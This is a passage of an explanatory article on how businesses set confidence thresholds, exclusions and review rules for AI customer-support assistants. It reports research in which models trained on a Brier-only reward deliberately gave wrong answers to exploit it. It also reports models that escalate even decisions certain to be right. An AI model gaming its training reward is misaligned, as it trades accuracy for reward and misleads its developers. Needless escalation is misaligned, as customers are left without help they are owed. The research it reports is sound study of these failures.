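| OpenCX | The channel's setting | Channel and topic; one conversation under the 2026 design | Autopilot or draft mode | Workflow rules the business writes |
| Relay | Off | Category of reply | 90% to 98%, depending on reply type | Fixed list of sensitive topics |
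| Trengo | No starting mode named; Supervised Mode recommended | Each AI agent | Supervised or Autopilot | Conversations the agent chooses to escalate |
| Weav | High confidence | Workspace, with one email agent at a time | Four confidence levels, or never send | Escalation rules the business writes |
| Zendesk auto assist | Needs an administrator to turn on a mode | Groups of staff | Suggests only when confident, in confidence mode | A person approves every reply |

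Weav calls the slider's High setting its "conservative default", which suggests that if a business assigns an agent to email and leaves the slider alone, the highest-scoring replies will be sent automatically. A business that wants a person to send every reply would have to choose "Never auto-send". An administrator can miss this because "conservative" sounds as though somebody will check the replies.

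### Settings for four messages

The shop can let the assistant answer "Are you open on Easter Monday?" automatically if the reply passes the threshold, because the answer is easy to check and commits the shop to nothing. A wrong answer could still lead to a wasted drive, so the assistant should use a page that staff keep up to date. If the page doesn't mention Easter, the assistant should pass the question to staff instead of assuming that the usual Monday hours apply.

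When a customer writes, "My lamp was supposed to come on Tuesday," the assistant can send the tracking status if it finds exactly one order under the sender's email address. If it can't identify the order, it can ask for the order number, as Relay does with one targeted question and a single follow-up before it hands over. It shouldn't offer compensation or promise a new date that the carrier hasn't given. If the parcel hasn't moved for a week, the reply should become a draft, because someone may have to send another lamp.

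Suppose a customer writes, "The £450 chandelier arrived cracked and I want my money back." The request is above the shop's £200 limit, so the score doesn't matter. The assistant can collect photographs and the order number, then draft a reply for a manager who can approve the refund. It can also automatically acknowledge the request and say when the customer will hear back, provided it doesn't suggest that the refund will be approved.

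A message such as "If I don't have my money by Friday, you'll hear from my solicitor" should go straight to a named person, with the earlier conversation attached and no draft reply. A polite automatic apology might read as an admission. The customer may also have copied in the solicitor, and Sher notes that Fin replies to everyone on an email thread by default.

One email can contain more than one of these requests. If a customer asks about opening hours and threatens legal action, the stricter setting has to apply to the whole email. When several Freshdesk agents could answer a ticket, Freshdesk runs only the first match. A shop with one agent for general questions and another for disputes should put the dispute agent first.

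### How settings fail

A single threshold works poorly when topics differ in difficulty. Freshdesk recommends High caution for billing and Medium for general questions, but it allows only one level per agent, so a shop that gets both in one inbox has to choose one level for both. These invented figures split the earlier example of 100 drafts by topic. The topic columns show how many sent replies were correct.

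| Setting | Simple questions | Parcels | Refunds | Coverage | Accuracy of sent replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 for everything | 30 of 30 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.95 for everything | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 | 5 of 6 | 40% | 97.5% |
| 0.85, with refunds excluded | 30 of 30 | 19 of 20 | None sent | 50% | 98% |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 prevents two wrong replies but holds back 18 correct ones, ten of them to simple questions. Excluding refund questions also prevents two wrong replies but holds back only eight correct ones. The exclusion works better here because most of the errors are about refunds. It would lose this advantage if errors were spread evenly across topics.

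Keyword exclusions fail when customers use different words. Sher's example workflow sends any email containing "billing" to the billing team. A customer who writes "You took the money twice" has a billing problem but doesn't use the word. Sher recommends sending Fin any message that matches no keyword, so this customer would get an automatic reply. Keyword exclusions also block automatic replies to harmless messages, such as "I don't need a refund, just a new bulb."

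Keyword lists miss more requests when customers write in several languages. Freshdesk's assistant can reply in more than 60 languages and regional variants, but an English keyword list won't recognise a refund request in Welsh. A classifier that sorts messages by meaning should do better. Fin can classify conversations by topic, mood and urgency, and a workflow can use the result to pass a conversation to staff.

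The company should also keep the keywords, and exclude a message if either method flags it. If keywords catch 70% of disputes and the classifier catches 90%, together they would catch 97% if their misses were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because both methods may miss the same oddly worded complaint.

Even a good filter fails if it reads only the first message. Suppose a customer asks where her lamp is, and the assistant sends the tracking status. Two days later she writes that it arrived broken, then asks for her money back, and finally says she will ask her bank to reverse the payment. If the software filed the conversation under late parcels, it may still apply the late-parcel setting to her last message and reply automatically.

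Limits on the length of a conversation don't solve this. The lowest limit a business can set in Freshdesk is ten exchanges, and a customer can threaten a chargeback in the third. Fin hands the conversation to a person when the customer clearly asks for one. If the customer is angry or has repeated herself for three rounds, Fin offers a handover but doesn't make one automatically unless the business has written a stricter rule. For a long time, Zendesk limited its email agent to one type of request per conversation, which would stop some of this drift. After customers complained that the limit was too restrictive, Zendesk made it adjustable but kept one as the default.

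The assistant should instead check every new message against the exclusions, and it should be able to tighten the setting but not loosen it. Once the customer mentions her bank, the conversation stays with staff until one of them releases it. She may have to wait for a simple answer about opening hours, but that is a minor inconvenience.

Correct settings can also fail to apply. In Freshdesk, changes to the handover settings affect only new tickets, so excluding a topic doesn't protect conversations that have already begun. Sher warns that Fin's simple setup takes priority over workflows, so if a business uses both, the exclusions in its workflow may never run. While designing their mode switch, the engineers at OpenCX noticed that some channels recalculated the mode from the channel's setting instead of using the stored value. Changing only the stored value would have had no effect on those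 channels, without any warning. A company can catch faults like these by sending a message on an excluded topic through every channel from an ordinary customer account, and then raising an excluded topic midway through a harmless conversation.

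## Choosing a confidence score

Some messages go to staff under the exclusions. For the rest, companies use a confidence score to decide which replies to send without human review. They can compute this score in several ways. In the earlier example of the customer with the clearance lamp, the assistant drafted a reply that gives her 30 days to return it, when the limit is 14. A useful score would be low for that draft.

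### How each score works

The score that takes the least computation comes from the search. The software turns the customer's message and each help article into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the similarity between the message and the best-matching article. It takes almost no extra computation because the assistant runs the search anyway. The lamp email closely matches the returns page, so the draft gets a high score. The software computes this score before the assistant writes the draft, so mistakes in the draft can't lower it.

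Another score uses the probabilities the model works with as it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a reply of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>L</sub>, the average token probability is usually the geometric mean:

$$c = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_L\right)^{1/L}.$$

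This score requires the model provider to release the probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues couldn't compute it for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *I-CALM* (2026) because the providers didn't release them.

The average also hides doubt about a single fact. Suppose the lamp reply has 60 tokens, and the model gives 59 of them a probability of 0.98 but gives "30", the returns period, only 0.50. The score is 0.97, compared with 0.98 if "30" had the same probability as the other tokens. The score also falls when the model splits its probability evenly between openings such as "Hi", "Hello" and "Dear", even though this doesn't make the returns period any less certain.

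A company can also prompt the model to end its draft with a numerical confidence score. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But if the model has overlooked the clearance sale, nothing obvious would lower the score. Scores from small models are especially unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

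A second model can act as a judge, estimating the probability that the draft is correct from the customer's message, the evidence and the draft itself. The company pays for another model call, and the estimate depends on the evidence the judge is given. If it gets the returns page but not the order, it will confirm the 30 days. If the judge is the same model that wrote the draft, it may also repeat the original misreading.

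Measuring agreement among several drafts takes more computing. The assistant writes the reply four more times, with some randomness, and the software counts how many of the new drafts give the same answer as the original. If the original says 30 days, and three new drafts say 30 and one says 14, the score is 0.75. The software has to compare meanings, because two correct replies can use different words. Writing four extra drafts may take too long for live chat. An assistant that issues refunds also needs to write the drafts in a test copy of the shop's systems, because otherwise it could issue the same refund five times. Agreement catches only mistakes that the model makes some of the time. If the order record doesn't show that the lamp was a clearance item, all five drafts will wrongly say 30 days and the score will be 1.

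Finally, a company can train a classifier on replies that people have already marked right or wrong, so that it learns which features tend to go with mistakes. The classifier can read just the text or the language model's internal state, which is the set of numbers the model has computed by the time it finishes the reply. Most commercial providers don't expose this internal state. For training data, a support team can use its reviewers' decisions, as *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* did with operators' acceptances and corrections. But the classifier then also learns from the mistakes reviewers miss. If they keep approving drafts that misapply the clearance rule, it learns that those drafts are correct.

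### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of replies given that score that are correct, so about 90% of replies scored 0.9 are correct. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the score ranks correct replies above incorrect ones. Three hypothetical scores for the same 100 drafts, 81 of them correct, show the difference.

| Score | 50 drafts, 49 correct | 50 drafts, 32 correct | Calibrated | Separates the two groups |
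| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.81 | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| Sharp | 0.98 | 0.64 | Yes | Yes |
| Timid | 0.70 | 0.40 | No | Yes |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, because 81% of the drafts scored 0.81 are correct. But it is useless for choosing which drafts to send, because a threshold of 0.81 or lower sends all 100 and any higher threshold sends none. With the sharp score, the company can send the better 50 drafts, 98% of which are correct. The timid score is far too low throughout, but a threshold of 0.70 selects the same 50 drafts.

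A vendor that reports only calibration can therefore make a poor score look good. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups replies by score and averages the gap between each group's score and its share of correct replies. It is 0 for the flat score and 0.26 for the timid one. The usual measure of discrimination, ROC-AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct reply scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the flat score, no better than chance, and 0.78 for the other two.

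The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct reply counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so lower is better. If the overall share of correct replies is *ȳ*, the Brier score breaks down as

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

Here the calibration error uses squared gaps, and resolution measures how far the groups' shares of correct replies differ from the overall share. The sharp score gets 0.125, the flat score 0.154 and the timid score 0.193. The timid score is the worst of the three by this measure, although the company could pick the right drafts using it alone.

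Rescaling would fix it. Platt scaling, a common method, takes a score *s* and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to replies whose outcomes are known:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With *a* = 2.65 and *b* = 1.65, the timid score's 0.70 becomes 0.98 and its 0.40 becomes 0.64, which makes it identical to the sharp score. But as long as *a* is positive, rescaling keeps replies in the same order, so it can't move a correct reply above an incorrect one that scored higher. It also keeps equal scores equal, so it can't separate the flat score's 100 drafts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) reports that, in experiments that included simulated customer service, recalibration could substantially change the quality of the probabilities while leaving measures of ranking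 nearly unchanged.

Rescaling each topic separately can change how replies from different topics rank against each other. If a score of 0.9 means 97% accuracy on parcels but 80% on refunds, separate rescaling ranks a parcel reply scored 0.9 above a refund reply with the same original score. The order within each topic stays the same, so the improvement in ranking comes from the added information about the topic.

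### Eight scores on the same answers

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared eight scores by how many answers each would let a company automate. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open model, answered 10,705 questions, 81% of them correctly. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase in a given passage. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

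The best score came from a classifier that read the model's internal state. After each answer, the model holds 2,304 numbers for the last token. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Alves and Vermeersch trained it on about 75,000 answers to other questions, which a program had marked against reference answers. For companies whose model provider doesn't expose internal states, they also trained three classifiers that read only the text. They also tested Laya, a model built to return a probability instead of text.

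The table gives coverage at three accuracy targets on the original questions, then at the 95% target on six other sets of questions. The text-only row shows whichever of the three text-only scores had the highest coverage at the 95% target on the original questions.

| Score | ROC-AUC | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target | 95% target, unfamiliar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
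| Classifier on internal state | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Classifier on text only | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Average token probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Model as judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the 90% target, average token probability looks like a reasonable free alternative to the trained classifier. At 95% it automates a quarter as much, because it gives some wrong answers its highest scores and a company has to set an extreme threshold to exclude them. ROC-AUC doesn't reveal this weakness because it averages over all the answers, while a strict target depends on the highest-scoring ones. A company should therefore compare scores by their coverage at the accuracy it needs.

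The choice of tokens also mattered. The 0.80 for token probability came from the short answer alone. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over everything the model wrote, including a longer explanation and formatting, the figure fell to 0.64. Averaging over a whole email has the same problem, since most of its words aren't the answer.

The judge and the model's stated confidence failed mainly because they were coarse. Across 10,705 answers, the judge used only 13 different values and the stated confidence only 8, which left few places to set a threshold. Yet their calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the internal-state classifier. They resembled the flat score in the example, while the classifier resembled the timid one. Platt scaling cut the classifier's calibration error to 0.006 without changing how it ranked the answers.

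If the shop got the same results on 5,000 replies a week, the classifier would send 3,105 of them at the 95% target, including about 155 wrong ones. Reviewers would see a larger share of wrong drafts than before, because 43% of the answers the classifier held back were wrong, compared with 19% overall. Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors they tested paid less attention when most drafts were fine. If the same is true of support staff, they may review the held-back drafts more carefully.

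The gains shrank on unfamiliar material. Alves and Vermeersch applied the same classifier to 8,724 questions from six datasets it hadn't trained on. The language model answered only 65% of these correctly. The classifier still ranked answers better than any other score, but its coverage at the 95% target fell to 20.7%, and no other score exceeded 0.4%. The 20.7% is a best case, because they chose the threshold using the same answers they used to measure coverage. When they kept a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. A lamp shop could see a similar drop if it starts selling sofas.

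These percentages are not a sound basis for a support team's plans. The language model was tiny by current standards, and the same model acted as judge and rated its own answers, so the two worst results are weak evidence of how a stronger judge would perform. Almost all the questions tested reading comprehension, with answers a few words long that could be found in the passage. A support reply may be right in five sentences and wrong in the sixth, and the help articles may not cover the question. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the judge's ROC-AUC was 0.66 and the classifier's was 0.62, a difference too small to be reliable with so few answers. The comparison also didn't test agreement among several drafts as a confidence score. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and funded the work.

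The study is more useful as a warning about high targets, because a score that works well at a 90% target may automate almost no replies at 95%. It also gives a reason to try a trained classifier, but at 5,000 emails a week, the shop would need 15 weeks to collect 75,000 labels, even if staff checked every draft. A simpler classifier or an easier set of questions might need far fewer labels.

### Stated confidence in larger models

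Larger models are better at stating their confidence, though not all of them are good at it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as one human volunteer's 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would get 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

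The best results can't come from stating the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.143. Its actual score was better, at 0.103, which means that its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Some of that separation may have been easy, however, because a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model needs little self-knowledge to recognise that its answer to such a question is a guess. Nothing in the clearance lamp example makes that so obvious. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked 20 models for yes-or-no confidence judgements on six benchmarks, and gives a more pessimistic answer on whether models know what they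 know.

Within each family and generation, the larger model did better in ConfidenceBench, but newer models didn't always improve on older ones. For example, Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation. A company that switches to a newer or cheaper model therefore can't assume that the new model's stated confidence will mean the same thing as the old one's.

Zong and colleagues tested stated confidence as a threshold, using questions about obscure facts. GPT-5 mini answered nearly all of them and got 53% of its answers wrong. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence reduced the error rate to 32%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, keeping 71% of answers reduced the error rate from 44% to 33%, so its stated confidence was somewhat useful despite being badly calibrated. Support assistants should make fewer errors to begin with because they have help articles to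 work from, but these results don't show that a threshold on stated confidence could reach 95% accuracy.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately by rewarding it when the number fits the outcome. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how this can go wrong. Suppose the only reward is the negative Brier score, and the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly. If it gives its best answer and states 70%, its expected reward is −0.21. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence near zero, its reward is higher, at almost 0. Adding one point for a correct answer fixes this, because the expected reward for the best answer rises to 0.49. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with badly designed rewards exploited them on some questions. A vendor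 that advertises calibrated confidence should be able to show that the training didn't reduce accuracy.

### Assistants that take several steps

Suppose the assistant handles a lamp return itself. It finds the order, checks the return rule, creates a return label and writes an email. If it picks the wrong order, it can do every later step correctly and still send the wrong label. A confidence score for the final email alone would not reflect this mistake, because the email accurately describes what the assistant did.

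Scoring each step and multiplying the results seems like a natural solution, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that it can fail even if every step's score is perfectly calibrated. For two steps with success probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, d_1 d_2, \qquad \text{where } d_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

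If a task has two steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, multiplying the rates gives an 81% chance that both succeed. The true figure is 90% if the steps always fail together and 80% if they never do. With five such steps, multiplying gives 59%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The company can't tell where it falls in that range without checking how often complete tasks succeed.

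Lin and colleagues also asked models, at each step, how likely they were to get the final answer right. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up answers to 300 questions and got 72% right. In the early steps, its stated chance of success was about 25 percentage points higher than its actual success rate. In the late steps, the gap was 61 points, based on only 13 observations. Qwen2.5-32B, an older and weaker model, answered fewer of the same questions correctly but had half the calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage on single multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to this task.

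Early mistakes usually led to failure on longer tasks. In a simulated household, where models had up to 50 steps to complete a chore, Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through, and Llama-3.1-8B about a fifth. At that step, both models' average stated confidence in what they were doing was above 0.84. They often got back to where they had been before the error, but had used too many steps by then, and only 10% of those attempts succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

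Llama's stated confidence in the whole task had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be higher when the model was going to fail. Rescaling reduced the calibration error almost to zero, but only by making the score nearly the same every time, which is a real example of the flat score. Small models doing chores are very different from support assistants, and most support requests take far fewer than 50 steps, so these failures may be less severe in customer support.

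*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) provides evidence closer to customer support. It tested five models on tool-using tasks, including some with simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. How well token probability worked depended on the model and on which turns were counted. On the phone company's tasks, the probability of Qwen3.5-9B's first turn had an AUROC of 0.23, while the average over all its turns had 0.73. For GPT-4o mini on the same tasks, the first turn had 0.61 and the average 0.38. A vendor that tuned its method on one model could therefore end up with a score worse than chance after switching to another. These estimates are rough because each is based on about a hundred tasks.

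Of the methods that take little compute, asking the model to assess the transcript of the whole task worked best in most tests. Running the task three more times and comparing the runs often worked better. It was most useful to compare which actions the assistant took, or to have a separate model judge whether the runs had reached the same outcome. No method worked well for every model and every kind of task.

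*TRACER* (2026) looks for signs of trouble in the conversation, such as the assistant repeating itself or contradicting a tool's output. A shop can check for simple contradictions with ordinary code. If the refund system returned an error and the draft says "I've refunded you", the reply should go to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

### The objection to numeric thresholds

*When Should AI Escalate to a Human?* (2026), published by the support assistant vendor My AskAI, argues that companies should stop setting confidence thresholds. It says thresholds made sense for older classifiers, which produced real probabilities, but a language model's score is usually the model's own rating of its answer, which My AskAI calls "a judgment call dressed up as a number". Two models rate the same answer differently, and one model can change its rating from one request to the next. A single threshold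 also doesn't account for the difference in risk between a question about a late parcel and one about insurance cover.

My AskAI recommends checking whether the assistant has the information it needs, and whether a person should handle the topic even if it does. If the assistant is unsure, it should ask the customer a question before handing the conversation to a person. It should also hand over when the customer is upset or asks for a person.

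A confidence threshold can't replace an exclusion list, and an untested model's rating of its own confidence deserves little trust. Missing information is a common reason for poor answers. My AskAI reports that Edel Optics, an eyewear retailer, raised the share of conversations its assistant resolved from 25% to 79% after connecting it to order, delivery and return data. However, My AskAI counts a conversation as resolved if it never went to a person, so the increase doesn't show how many answers were correct.

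The argument against numbers is weaker. It applies mainly to self-ratings, and a company can instead use a trained classifier to score the finished reply. My AskAI says thresholds were made for this kind of tool. Older classifiers' probabilities weren't automatically calibrated either. The best classifier in Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, a standard logistic regression, was badly calibrated until they rescaled it. If a rating changes from one request to the next, the ranking gets worse, but the company can measure how much worse on its checked drafts.

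Asking whether the assistant has enough information doesn't remove the threshold either. The software still needs a cut-off for what counts as enough, and it will sometimes get this wrong, but the company can't see or adjust the cut-off. My AskAI considers this an advantage because it thinks answer quality is the vendor's job, but the company may be liable for a misleading reply. The clearance lamp example also passes My AskAI's test, since the assistant had both the returns page and the order but combined them wrongly.

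If a company can't get a better score than a self-rating, it should keep the exclusions and the clarifying questions, and use the self-rating only if its own checked drafts show that it ranks correct replies above incorrect ones. If the drafts don't show this, human review is better for any topic where a wrong answer would be expensive.

### What a correctness score leaves out

Even an excellent confidence score predicts only what its designers counted as correct, usually that the reply agrees with the evidence the assistant had.

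Suppose the shop shortens its ordinary returns period from 30 days to 21 but forgets to update the help article. The article still matches the customer's question. The model copies "30 days" with high probability, the judge confirms it against the same article, and all five drafts agree. If reviewers also check drafts against that article, a classifier trained on their decisions will learn to treat the wrong answer as right. The shop needs someone responsible for each article and a date by which they must check it. The software can then hold back any reply that relies on an article overdue for a check.

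A reply based on the wrong customer's order can also get a high confidence score. A few lines of code can compare the order's email address with the sender's, which is more reliable than any model's score. Lin and colleagues give emailing the wrong recipient as their example of a mistake that may be impossible to undo, unlike opening the wrong file.

Tone needs its own labels. Alves and Vermeersch suggest that the same kind of classifier could predict safety or compliance if people labeled answers for them, and a company could try this with tone. It should set a separate threshold for tone, so that an accurate but cruel reply isn't sent without review. It is still safer to exclude messages like the widow's request to close her husband's account from automatic replies, since a company will have few such messages to train on.

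Finally, a reply can be true and still fail to answer the customer. The lamp customer asked whether she could return it and who pays the postage, so a reply that covers only the return is incomplete. The bank's accurate explanation of transfers has the same fault, with worse consequences, because the customer was reporting fraud. A model could check for this by listing everything the customer asked or reported before it sees the draft, then looking for each item in the draft. Reviewers can help by marking separately whether the reply is true and whether it deals with what the customer wrote. If they record only whether it is true, the company will have no data to train or test the check.

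## Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

A confidence score ranks drafts, but the company still has to choose the minimum score for sending one without review. The right threshold depends on how much a wrong reply costs compared with a review.

Suppose a review costs *c*, a wrong reply that reaches a customer costs *w*, and a draft has probability *p* of being correct. If the assistant sends the draft, the average loss is (1 − *p*)*w*. If a person reviews it and catches any error, the company pays *c*. Sending is cheaper when

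$$(1-p)\,w < c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1-\frac{c}{w}.$$

If a review costs $3 and a wrong reply costs $60, the threshold is 0.95. A draft with a 96% chance of being correct has an expected loss of $2.40, so the assistant should send it. At 94% the expected loss is $3.60, and a person should read it. If a wrong reply costs $600, the threshold rises to 0.995. If a wrong reply costs less than $3, the threshold is below zero and review always costs more than it saves.

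This is Chow's rule from 1970, applied to replies. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a version that also counts the cost of a correct answer. Suppose the vendor charges $0.75 for every automatic reply, much as Help Scout does for resolved conversations. A review then costs $2.25 more than sending the reply automatically, so the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.9625.

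The rule uses the probability that a reply is correct, so the company must first calibrate the raw score on its checked drafts. Calibration matters most near the threshold because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side the probability falls. At a threshold of 0.95, the decision is the same whether a draft's true probability is 0.97 or 0.99.

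### When reviewers miss errors or fall behind

Reviewers don't catch everything. If they miss a share *m* of errors, a reviewed draft costs *c* + *m*(1 − *p*)*w*, and the threshold becomes

$$p > 1-\frac{c}{(1-m)\,w}.$$

If a review costs $3 and an error costs $60, the threshold is 0.95 when reviewers catch every error and 0.90 when they miss half. It falls to 0.85 when they miss two thirds, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did.

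Worse reviewers justify more automatic replies because the errors they miss make reviewing more expensive relative to sending without review. At 0.90, with half the errors missed, sending and reviewing each cost $6 on average. A reviewer who caught every error would bring the cost of reviewing down to $3, so the company should try to improve its reviews before it lowers the threshold.

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, accounts for this with *r*, the chance that a reply is wrong after review, whatever the reason. The threshold is then 1 − *r* − *c*/*w*, or 0.93 if 2% of reviewed replies are wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the same kind of rule for a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one.

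Lonkar's version also suits products that pass a message to staff without a draft. Suppose writing a reply from scratch costs $11, and staff get 98% of replies right, as the team at Chase estimated for the bank. If an error costs $60, the threshold is 0.98 − 11/60, or about 0.80. A company that lets staff see the drafts can set a stricter threshold, because each message it holds back costs less to handle.

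Review also makes customers wait, and accounting for that wait lowers the threshold. The size of the effect depends on how busy the review team is. In the queueing model in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) replace *c* with the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the congestion it causes, so the threshold changes with the backlog. When their queue is full, the system has to send every answer. A support team shouldn't copy this rule, since it can tell customers about the delay and keep excluded messages with staff.

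A backlog also makes reviewers less careful. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when attention is scarce, it is rational for reviewers to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. This raises *m* and lowers the threshold further. But some of the wrong replies return to the same queue as complaints and corrections. The company has to count that work in *w*, which pushes the threshold up again. If it leaves this work out, it may respond to every backlog by setting the threshold too low, which adds more work to the queue.

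*The Confidence Threshold Playbook*, a guide by Singla from the support-software vendor Fini, recommends a lower threshold when nobody is on shift, because customers would have to wait for a human review. But the threshold stays the same if the cost of a review, including the wait, and the cost of an error both double at night.

Only reviewed answers reveal the assistant's accuracy, so Saketos and colleagues' algorithm starts from a pessimistic estimate at each confidence level and sends more messages to experts until the evidence improves. An algorithm that relied on its early estimates could stop reviewing a group of replies after a lucky run and never correct them. This is a reason to review somewhat more than the simple formula suggests, especially at first.

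### The last replies admitted

The rule applies to each reply, but companies usually look at average accuracy across all replies. Suppose the assistant writes 100 replies, of which 80 have a 99% chance of being right and 20 have an 80% chance. If the company sends them all without review, average accuracy is 95.2%, which looks just good enough when an error costs $60 and a review costs $3.

But each of the 20 weaker replies carries an expected loss of $12, four times the cost of reviewing it. If reviewers catch every error, the three possible policies cost:

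| Policy | Expected errors | Review | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send all 100 | $288 | $0 | $288 |
| Send 80, review 20 | $48 | $60 | $108 |
| Review all 100 | $0 | $300 | $300 |

A company that aimed for 95% average accuracy would send all 100 and pay almost as much as if it had reviewed every one.

The 95% accuracy in the earlier table of 100 drafts has the same problem. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would hold back 20 of the sent replies, of which 18 (90%) were correct. At that accuracy, sending each one without review has an expected loss of $6, so the company should review them.

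Singla recommends measuring the accuracy of replies that score just above the threshold. In the guide's example, replies that score at least 0.90 are right 97% of the time, and replies between 0.80 and 0.89 are right 89% of the time. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would reduce average accuracy only to about 94%. The company should base its decision on the 89% figure, because it measures the accuracy of the additional replies that would be sent without review.

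### Letting the assistant decide when to escalate

A company could tell the assistant what errors and reviews cost and let it decide when to ask for help, instead of setting a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well language models make that decision.

They start from the same formula. If a model's estimate of its own accuracy is perfectly calibrated, they prove that 1 − *c*/*w* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. (Strictly, it is the only one if some cases fall just above and just below it. In the example of 80 strong and 20 weak replies, any threshold between 0.80 and 0.99 works equally well.)

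Their second theorem concerns models whose estimates are too high or too low by a constant μ. A model that overstates its accuracy by μ and uses a threshold τ behaves as if the threshold were τ − μ. The expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. With a threshold of 0.95 and estimates five percentage points too high, the model sends replies that have only a 90% chance of being right, at an expected loss of $6 each.

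DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families. Their four main tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They used a fifth set, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a robustness check.

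The model first predicted the human decision. It then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt included a statistical hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy of these hints to see how escalation changed. For each model, they fitted a straight line to this relationship and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

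Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but the implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as an escalation, and Llama 4 Maverick's 92% makes sense if an error costs about 12 times as much. No costs could justify a threshold above 100%, which implies escalating most decisions even when they are certain to be right. However, the figures above 100% come from extending a fitted line.

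Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's. The two Qwen models, with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters, were 25 points apart. The prompts in these runs didn't mention costs, so the models had no target threshold. These differences show that a company can't infer how cautious a new model will be from the one it replaces.

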